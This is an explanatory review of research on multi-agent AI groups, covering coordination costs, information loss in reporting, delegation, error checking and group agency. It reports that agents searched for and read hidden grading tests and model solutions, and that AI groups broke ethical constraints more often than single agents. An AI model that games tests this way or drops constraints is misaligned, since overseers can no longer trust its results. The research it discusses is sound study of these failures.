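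In a 1937 article, the economist Ronald Coase used coordination costs to explain why firms exist. He argued that trading services in a market is costly, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price and draw up a contract. People work under managers instead where giving instructions is cheaper, and firms stop growing where organising one more activity internally would cost more than buying it.

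Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, adapts this argument to AI groups. Their transaction costs usually come from passing context from one agent to another, and include the detail lost in summaries and the work of checking what arrives. Dividing a job is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed those costs. Some of the problems that Coase's successors studied, such as hard bargaining and broken promises, come from human motives. Instances that work for one owner may have nothing to bargain over, but each still needs information about what the others have done.

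In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave groups and single agents the same total budget. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups had a coordinator, decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups combined the two. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, across all six benchmarks and on three of them separately. The finance figure for independent groups is approximate.

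| Arrangement | Turns per task | All six | Finance | Planning | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6 | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0 | 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3 | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 34.6 | 51.1 |

Groups did far better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. They did far worse at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, and they invented subtasks such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. A single agent did slightly better on the software tasks, which are closest to the shop's project, but each combination was tested on only twenty tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

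Having fewer lines of communication did not save turns, since the centralised groups took slightly more than the decentralised ones. Across all arrangements, Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for a group of six and 157 for a group of ten. These are extrapolations from groups of up to four, and the arrangement matters as much as the size. Groups of three averaged anything from 11 to 26 turns.

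The best-supported finding of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is that groups gain less when a single agent is already good at the task. The turning point was a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent. The study tested models from 2025, and newer models pass that mark on more tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the principle on agents that help a customer under a written policy. With its main simulated user, a single agent did better than a group at every level of ability. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so a coordinator can't divide the job in advance. However, the group was at a disadvantage in that test because its planner could not see the descriptions of the tools it was assigning.

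Coordination can reduce performance even between two agents, which have only one link. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program, and the features could conflict. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. The number of possible links therefore cannot be the only reason that coordination reduces performance.

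The formula is also a poor guide to how much a large group will talk. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most file operations in 1,902 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which wrote small Python programs alone or in teams of up to sixteen. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, as the formula predicts. But much of that growth came from a round of introductions at the start, and the growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to address everyone at once. When the work was a chain of steps, agents in teams of sixteen sent one another hardly any individual messages.

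Some of these teams had eight agents for a specification with four parts. The four agents without a part sent 62 per cent of the messages, since they had to ask the others for everything. Frederick Brooks observed something similar in late software projects, where newcomers take up the time of the people who know the work.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size directly. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications and found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight. But total use kept rising with every increase in size, and the measure ignores the quality of the result. A simple formula shows why the dip proves little. Suppose that planning costs a fixed amount *F*, each agent costs *c*, and coordination costs *d* times the square of the team size. The cost per agent is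 then

*F*/*n* + *c* + *dn*

which falls at first and then rises, with its minimum at √(*F*/*d*). The early fall comes only from dividing the fixed cost among more agents, and it would appear even if the extra agents did nothing useful.

Destefanis and Aste found that trying to create a hierarchy by naming one agent the coordinator in its prompt did not make that agent a centre of communication or reliably improve success. A human manager's title usually comes with the power to assign work and to reward or dismiss people, but a title in a prompt changes little unless the software routes work and messages to match.

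Shared memory helps more. In a software team it can be a set of files that every member reads and updates, so one entry replaces many separate messages. Requiring agents to coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42 per cent in teams of eight on a task that otherwise took many messages. On the chain of steps, the requirement added overhead because the agents already coordinated through the files they were producing. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a shared store in which agents publish findings and cite one another's messages. Groups that used it kept improving up to 128 agents, while rival systems levelled off or got worse, apparently because their agents read without limit. Larger groups also use more computing, which may explain part of the improvement, so the result does not prove a gain at an equal computing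 budget.

People share files too, but an instance can take up a stranger's work by reading the record, without needing to know or trust the stranger. Agents in the same store that missed four of every five steps could still pick up where the group had got to. But Liu points out that once an error gets into shared memory, the whole group may treat it as fact.

### Loss in reporting

A report that passes through several layers can lose something at each one. If every layer keeps 90 per cent of what matters, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) remains after five layers. In the shop's project, news of a fault might pass through two layers, a coder and the coordinator, before it reaches the shop's owner, which would leave 81 per cent.

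The number of reporting layers depends on how many subordinates each superior has the attention to follow. If each can follow four, an organisation of 1,365 members needs five layers. If each can follow 37, it needs only two, and 81 per cent of the information survives instead of 59 per cent. A larger context window could therefore let an AI hierarchy use fewer layers and lose less information, provided that a coordinator with 37 reports to read does not cut more from each one.

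The arithmetic assumes that every item matters equally and that losses are independent. A summary that leaves out only what the reader doesn't need can be much shorter than the original and nearly as useful, but a bad summary may omit the one fact that matters, or the doubt attached to it. According to Liu, AI agents tend to treat compressed summaries as authoritative, and a coder's "this probably works" can easily reach the owner as "this works".

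A group can have all the information it needs and still fail to make a decision. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation, and all ten runs failed because the agents didn't settle whether to round at each step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in every run but never agreed on a rule, because the question involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The choice affects the result. In a shop, for example, three items at £2.49 with 15 per cent off come to £6.36 if the program rounds each discounted price first, and £6.35 if it rounds only the total. A firm would normally leave such a question to a manager, and an AI group also needs someone to settle it.

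A layer in the middle can also prevent losses. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how often agents overlooked facts established earlier in the task. The rate was between 16 and 25 per cent for single agents and 8 per cent for groups with a coordinator that collected the other agents' findings. The 90 per cent rule is therefore a reason to be wary of long chains, but an extra layer does not necessarily make reports worse.

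Any division of labour compresses information, but people also leave things out on purpose. An employee may hide a delay to avoid blame, and a manager may pass on only the good news. Han let Llama and Mistral models misreport in a game where dishonesty could benefit them, and found no false report in 2,400 decisions. This is some evidence that instances can lack a motive behind much human concealment. However, it covers only two model families in one game, and Hyland and colleagues cite research in which advanced AI models behaved deceptively. Honest reporting is therefore worth testing in each system, whether its members are people or models.

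An AI group's software can save every message, file and command, so the group can attach the full record to every summary. It can also restore an instance from its saved text and ask the instance what it meant. A firm can't recover the exact state of mind in which an employee wrote a report. But attention is still limited even with a complete record, because someone has to find the relevant line in it.

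Better-organised reports don't always help either. In another of Han's experiments, a model answered questions about 7 points less accurately when it was given passages as a structured summary than when it was given the same passages in their original order.

### Delegation

When one party (the principal) sets a task for another (the agent), the agent learns things about the work that the principal doesn't know. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal–agent problem. Managers often respond by setting a target they can measure, but a worker can meet the target without achieving its purpose. If the shop's coordinator asks for code that passes the tests, a coder may deliver code that passes them but overcharges customers.

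In the usual version of the problem, the worker also wants something different from the employer, such as less effort or a bigger bonus, but the gap in knowledge doesn't depend on that conflict. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single agents and to AI groups acting as a consultancy or a software team. The groups achieved business goals better but broke ethical rules more often. Transcripts suggested that dividing the task was part of the cause. Agents working on one narrow part dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

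The shop's project could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner has promised not to track customers, and the coordinator asks a coder to stop people from using a code twice. Even if no one involved is lazy or greedy, a coder who never hears of the promise may build a tracking system because it works.

Agents can also pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose without anyone paying them a bonus. Destefanis and Aste graded each program with a hidden set of tests, and no prompt told the agents to look for it. The agents could reach the files in the main experiments, and a later check found that they had read the tests and the model solution. The researchers then ran 244 more trials with decoys in place of the real files, and the agents still looked for the answers in four fifths of the trials. Training might have rewarded habits that led to this searching, but the experiment did not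 test the cause. The searching casts doubt on the success rates from the main experiments, though the findings about coordinators and shared files held up in the trials with decoys.

Conflicts of interest can return when agents work for different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have private information and separate principals. Some of these failures cannot occur in a group with one owner, and an act that loyally serves one principal can fail another. If the shop hires a payment company's agent to write its checkout page, that agent may favour the payment company's products. The agent's instructions alone can create this conflict, even if it has no wishes of its own.

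Firms use audits to narrow the gap between what workers know and what managers can see. Han simulated a group in which some members could report a false answer for private gain. Auditing 10 per cent of reports increased the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. This helped more than raising the accuracy of each member's private information from 55 to 65 per cent. Penalties had no effect when inspectors could not tell a false report from a true one. This follows from the rules of the simulation, in which an undetected lie could not trigger a penalty, but real targets and sanctions also work only on what somebody can check.

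An AI group can close the gap in knowledge between reviewer and coder by making the reviewer a fork of the coder, a copy with the same files, messages and failed attempts in its context window. A human inspector can't know everything that the employee knew. But the fork may also accept the coder's mistaken assumptions, so a second reviewer that starts fresh may notice problems the fork misses, even though it knows less. Saved logs also help, although an instance's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer.

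Owners can also limit what a worker can do. Hyland and colleagues recommend giving each agent a narrow set of tools and permissions, and warn against letting one agent combine private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication. They would limit coordinators too, because a coordinator with access to everything would be the kind of all-powerful single agent that the group was meant to replace. These limits are in tension with what Shen and colleagues found, because restricting what a coder can see makes it safer in one respect but also makes it easier for the coder to overlook a constraint on the whole project.

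### Errors that spread and the cost of checking

When members build on one another's work, a mistake by one can become a premise for the rest. Suppose each of the shop's four coders has a 90 per cent chance of writing a correct part, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all four parts are correct is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If a reviewer finds 80 per cent of the faulty parts and the coders repair them, the chance that each part is correct rises to 98 per cent, and the chance that all four are correct rises to 92 per cent.

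A reviewer is clearly worth using in this example, but the coders will waste time on good work if it also rejects one correct part in ten. The calculation also leaves out faults that lie between the parts, like the disagreement over rounding. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every component cannot replace checking the system, because accidents can come from interactions among components that each work as designed.

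In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of AI groups built with seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Faults in system design, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, made up 44.2 per cent of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 per cent and poor checking for 23.5 per cent. Two attempts to repair such faults raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 points but did not eliminate the failures.

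According to the conference version of the paper, the categories come from a close study of 150 records, in which human experts agreed well on how to classify failures (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full set. The percentages measure how often each kind of failure occurred, not how much damage it did. Some failures don't come from working in a group, since a single agent can also repeat a step or forget what it has read. But more than half of all the failures concerned relations between agents or the checking of their work, and a more capable coder would not necessarily improve either.

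A chain of agents is especially vulnerable if each stage trusts the one before. In one forecasting exercise in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. People do this too when they assume a colleague has already checked a figure, but concern for their reputation or a sense of responsibility may make them check anyway. A model instance may have neither, so the lack of human motives can remove a safeguard as well as a source of trouble.

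Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate from the records of each run how much extra work coordination failures cause, so they don't suggest that an unchecked group makes seventeen times as many mistakes. Independent groups failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, which is only 1.2 times as many. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents, which supports having somebody compare the members' work.

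The reviewer also needs something to check against. Han slipped one false record into a set of clues. The record was correctly formatted, so a format check alone let it through. Comparing each record with its source kept it out and raised accuracy by 50 points. In a related test, several reports repeated the same misleading clue, and a group of small models that checked records against their sources beat repeated calls to the much larger model by 68 points. Voting and debate preserved the shared mistake, as they generally do with correlated errors. Puzzles like these have an exact original to consult, and the reviewer can run tests on the shop's price calculation, but few jobs in a firm offer such a clear comparison.

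*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested different ways of checking work by turning seven historical political systems into designs for AI groups. In the Tang dynasty design, one reviewer could send a plan back for revision before six ministries carried it out. The United States federal design had five reviews, and a rejection at any of them ended the task. The design based on Edo-period Japan let several domains work in parallel, while the Mongol one passed work down a chain. The other three designs came from Qin–Han China, the Soviet Union and ancient Athens. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 23 short tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email.

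| Design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |

With each model, the best design scored 57 to 61 points more than the worst, but which design was best differed between models. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer kept rejecting plans, up to fifteen times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. A bureaucracy can get stuck in the same way when an office keeps returning a form that the applicant doesn't know how to correct. The American design avoided endless revision but discarded work. If five successive reviewers each approve good work nine times in ten, only 59 per cent of it gets through, just as with five layers of lossy reports.

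These results are weak evidence about which political system is best, even for AI. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst designs shrank to between 8 and 12 points and the rankings changed. Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once. The designs also differed in their prompts and in how much computing they used. With MiniMax, for example, the Tang group had a large lead over the single agent but used about ten times as many tokens per task. The loops of rejection are better evidence than the rankings because they can be seen directly in the records.

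A firm that discovers a mistake late has to deal with what people have already learned, promised and built on it. An AI group can restore its instances and files to a point saved before the mistake and start again, as long as the mistake hasn't affected anything outside the group. It can also try several reviewers on copies of the same work. Each attempt uses computing power, and somebody still has to recognise which result is right.

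Better models may make some checks unnecessary. Han compared how much three strong models gained from rules that kept a shared record up to date, sent questions to the right expert or filtered strategic reports. DeepSeek V3.2 gained a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any of the three settings because it could work out the same thing from the raw information. Each setting had only ten trials, but the result gives the shop a practical way to judge whether its reviewer is useful. If one coder can see all the relevant files and finds the same faults unaided, the reviewer adds expense and little benefit. The reviewer is still worth having if it can see a file that the coder can't.

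## When a group has goals of its own

A group can lose information and let errors through and still be a group agent. What matters is whether it has beliefs and goals of its own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an agent of any kind, building on earlier work with his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
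- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, guided by those beliefs.

A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A company can arguably meet them too, if its accounts and reports count as beliefs and its adopted strategy counts as a goal. The conditions don't include feelings or consciousness, so an AI group could meet them without either. But the group needs fairly coherent beliefs. A shop that believes both that its checkout page is ready and that it isn't has no basis for deciding whether to release it.

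### Three votes with an inconsistent result

Suppose three instances have to decide whether the shop should release a new checkout page. They agree that it should do so if, and only if, the page calculates prices correctly and protects customers' card details. They vote on all three questions:

| | Prices correct? | Card details protected? | Release the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | yes | yes | yes |
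| Instance B | yes | no | no |
| Instance C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each instance's judgments are consistent with each other, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges who vote like the three instances would find the defendant liable if they voted on the two premises, but not if they voted directly on liability.

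A group can even make a decision that none of its members supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can afford the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so if the group decides by voting on the premises, it will make the sacrifice.

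A group may face these questions at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide, whatever the majority prefers by then. An AI group that keeps a record of its decisions has the same problem, even if new instances have replaced the ones that voted.

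### What a group must give up

A different voting rule does not necessarily solve the problem. List and Pettit consider every rule that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for any combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if members swap their sets of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

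They also want the group's judgments to be rational in three ways. The judgments should be complete, meaning that for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation; consistent, meaning that the group never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows logically from what it accepts. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee all these conditions when a group of two or more members judges two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

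The votes on the checkout page show why. Two instances accept *P* ("the prices are correct"), two accept *Q* ("the card details are protected"), and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". Since the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both *P* and *Q*", because it has rejected the negation. But that implies *P*, which the group has rejected. This argument doesn't assume majority rule, so requiring two thirds, or even letting the minority win, would not avoid the result.

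A group that wants coherent beliefs therefore has to relax at least one requirement:

| What the group gives up | How it decides | Result for the checkout page |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views line up | Depends on who changes their mind |
| Anonymity | One member has the final say | That member's verdict |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Release |
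| Completeness | The group accepts only what more than two thirds support | No judgment on any question |

A group could also tolerate contradictions or ignore what its beliefs imply, but List and Pettit think such beliefs would be too irrational to guide action.

Copies of one model may agree easily because they tend to share opinions, though they also share mistakes. Giving a coordinator the final say is also simple, but then the group's beliefs are just the coordinator's. Voting on premises gives the best reason to attribute beliefs to the group itself, because it can produce a conclusion that no member holds. But the members must agree on which propositions are the premises. A group that was sure the page was unsafe could just as logically start from that and infer that one of the premises was false.

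Voting on premises also gives members a reason to vote tactically. Instance B believes the prices are correct but opposes the release. If it votes "no" on the prices as well, that premise loses its majority and the page stays offline. An observer who treats the group as a single mind would conclude that the group doubts the price calculation, when in fact B voted against its own belief to block the release. This is a serious objection to explaining a group's behavior by its "beliefs" without looking at its members. The objection is weaker when members report honestly, as some language models did in Han's games.

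### Firms as a kind of artificial intelligence

In his 2021 article, List argues that organised groups and AI systems raise similar questions, because both can pursue goals without being individual human beings. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic "hardware". An AI group would combine the two, as an organisation whose members are software.

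List also defends the view that some group agents are real and not just figures of speech. Economists explain firms as profit-maximisers, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He argues that if we cannot explain what an entity does without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them. Disagreement among its members doesn't matter, as long as we still need to attribute a goal to the whole group to explain what it does.

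The argument does not extend to every group that cooperates. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on a street, workers on strike, and villagers who provide something for common use, because their individual agency explains what they do. By the same standard, most AI groups in experiments are not group agents. For example, when four AI instances solve a puzzle by forwarding facts to one another, the instructions each received are enough to explain the result.

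List's main concern is responsibility. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List expects similar gaps when autonomous AI systems cause harm, even if their designers, owners and operators were all careful. He tentatively proposes that companies and some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, in addition to the people involved. That may be a sensible way to assign liability, but our need to hold something responsible is not evidence that it has goals.

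### Whether agency depends on the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that calling something an agent is a way of predicting it. We can predict a volcano from the laws of physics, which he calls the physical stance, and an alarm clock from what its designer meant it to do, which he calls the design stance. We take the intentional stance when we predict a system by working out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List treats successful prediction as evidence that a system has beliefs and goals, whereas Dennett thinks that being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

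*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the observer a larger role. It starts from four properties of an agent: a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to pursue the goal. It argues that whether a system has each property depends on a choice by the observer, and it calls the set of choices a reference frame. For example, an observer may include a stick in the boundary around the person holding it, or leave it out. An observer can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Any behaviour fits a goal that values every outcome equally, so an observer needs a further principle to separate real goals from empty ones.

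In the shop, an observer could draw the boundary around one coder, the whole AI team, or the team and its human owner. If the boundary leaves out the owner, who supplies the goals, the team might seem to have none of its own. The larger system that includes the owner has both the goals and the means to pursue them.

Researchers in different fields can describe the same ant colony very differently. Ants that find food lay a chemical trail on the way home, and other ants are more likely to follow a strong trail than a weak one. An economist might treat the strength of a trail as a price that directs workers to valuable food. A biologist might see one large organism keeping itself alive, and a cognitive scientist might see a system that stores memories in its trails.

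These differences could matter in practice for a firm run entirely by AI agents. An economist might find that the firm obeys the law and allocates resources efficiently, and a programmer might find that every agent meets its stated objective. But someone studying its dealings with other firms might find that it was driving a race that harmed them all. An inspector who used only one of these descriptions could miss the danger and approve the firm.

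The ants behave the same way whoever is watching. They don't pay each other, so the "price" exists only in the economist's description, but economic equations can still predict where the ants will go. A sceptic might conclude that such descriptions can suggest useful questions but are neither true nor false, like the clusters a person may see in an evenly spaced grid of dots. That comparison isn't quite fair, because seeing a cluster doesn't help anyone predict anything.

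Both sides are partly right, because the observer chooses the description but the ants' behavior determines whether its predictions come true. Abel and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, and they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose one. Their argument is also purely philosophical, since they leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

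### Predicting how a group will respond

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise Dennett's idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which the group is one rational agent, correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the members' circumstances. Predicting only what the group already does would be too easy a test. They also exclude "trivial" agents, whose behaviour would never change, such as the broken thermostat.

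Their simplest example is an actor–critic program, which learns by trial and error. One part, the critic, tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the two together behave like a single agent that maximises it. The whole can therefore have a goal that neither part has, at least in the sense of "goal" that concerns prediction.

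They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The citizens differed in how they weighed the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new result from all the individual votes. They then tried to predict that result by treating each country as one agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that nothing would change.

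| Voting rule | Error with each country as one agent | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the greatest total benefit and charge voters for costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Choose the median proposal | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

How a group makes decisions can thus affect whether it behaves like an agent, even if its members stay the same. Each citizen has coherent preferences, but a country that keeps picking a new citizen at random to decide has no steady preference to predict. The method may also explain part of the failure, because a neural network had to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences altered the country's, which is harder when the outcome is random. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and the figures don't measure to what extent real countries are agents.

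Their motive is a worry that simple AI agents might accidentally form a collective agent with abilities and goals that no one intended. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which it describes as AI more capable than large organisations of people. But such a collective could be extremely capable and still pursue only the goals its operators set.

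### Looking for a boundary in the data

Jørgensen and colleagues decide in advance which members belong to the group. For a population of AI agents that interact freely, it would be useful to find the group boundaries from records of the agents' behaviour. *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (Hallgren, 2025), a draft survey of the mathematical tools, discusses several ways to do this, including Markov blankets, causal emergence and measures of synergy.

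A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary. Divide the world into a system's internal states μ, the external states η, the sensory states *s* through which the outside influences the inside, and the active states *a* through which the inside influences the outside. The sensory and active states form a blanket if

*p*(μ, η | *s*, *a*) = *p*(μ | *s*, *a*) × *p*(η | *s*, *a*)

This means that anyone who knows the states of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Suppose a coder in the shop's team receives all its information through written tickets and affects the others only through the code it submits. The tickets and code are then a blanket around the coder, because someone who knows them learns nothing more about what is in the coder's context window by reading a customer's original email.

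But the team has a blanket too, made up of the messages it exchanges with the owner and the pages that customers see. So does the shop, if we include the owner. Hallgren finds the same problem in living things, where cells, organs and whole organisms all have blankets, one inside another. He adds national borders as a larger example. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes any system with a blanket as if it acted to avoid surprising observations, which would mean there is an agent at every scale. A blanket may be necessary for a separate agent, but we can't tell from blankets alone whether the coder, the team or the shop has the goals.

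Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence tries to choose between scales. It asks at which scale a system's present state best determines its next one. Imagine setting a system to each of its *n* possible states equally often. The effective information (EI) measures, in bits, how much the next state reveals about which starting state was chosen:

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ log₂(*T*ᵢⱼ / *T̄*ⱼ)

Here *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *T̄*ⱼ is the average probability of moving to *j* over all starting states.

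Hoel's example is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random. If it starts in the fourth, it stays there.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each of the first three rows contributes log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), or about 0.415 bits, and the fourth contributes log₂(1/(1/4)), or 2 bits. The effective information is the average, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, the system has only two states and always stays in the one it is in. Each row then contributes log₂(1/(1/2)), or 1 bit, so the effective information is 1 bit. The grouped description has more effective information because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states.

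The gain depends on how we weight the starting states. The detailed calculation starts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, while the grouped calculation starts it there half the time. If we start the detailed system in state 4 half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time, it also yields exactly 1 bit. A defender of causal emergence can answer that someone who controls only the grouped states would naturally try each equally often. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the gain comes partly from how we choose to test the system.

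Identifying the right scale with this measure doesn't show that a system has a goal. The grouped system in the example just stays where it is, and nobody would call it an agent. The measure is also hard to apply to AI groups. Hallgren points out that the calculation requires the probability of every transition at every scale compared. Even a short message from a language model could take far more forms than anyone could test, so researchers would have to simplify an AI group heavily before applying the measure.

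### When a group behaves differently from its members

Experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can test an AI model alone and then in a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent rounds. Nobody asks the population to agree, but it usually settles on one word. To run thousands of games, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

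Groups of 24 sometimes departed from their members' first choices. Some exaggerated a slight preference, some developed a preference although their members began neutral, and some reversed their members' initial preference. Agents based on a Llama model initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". With "her" and "his", agents based on four different models began with almost the same preferences, yet groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

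A single agent's first choice would therefore predict the group's behaviour poorly. But the group's behaviour still follows from what its members do, if we include how they respond to past rounds. Flint and colleagues predict the outcome in large groups from those responses alone, without assuming that the group has goals of its own.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions on which models had a leaning of their own. Each population had 50 agents and two possible opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others thought and stated its own opinion, with no memory of earlier steps. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed

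*P*(*m*) = ½ (tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1)

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *h* measures their own leaning. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds the second, it chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time. A group that starts with such a majority will therefore keep it for a long time, although every member leans the other way.

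On a question about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, is in the range where a lasting reversal can happen. The researchers call the reversed groups "misaligned", which means that their opinion differs from the one a group would reach from an even split, not that it is wrong.

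The agents in that study saw opinions without arguments. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) finds that when agents with different evidence and positions discuss a case, the group often moves towards the answer the underlying model would give directly. Groups can also lose facts during the discussion. In cases that the model judged correctly when it had all the information, groups reached the wrong judgment 19.2 per cent of the time.

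Discussion can change moral judgments too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable actions were in a set of moral dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In groups, all six became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the sake of others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. Across the models, group discussion raised the odds of a higher rating on such dilemmas by about 80 per cent. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

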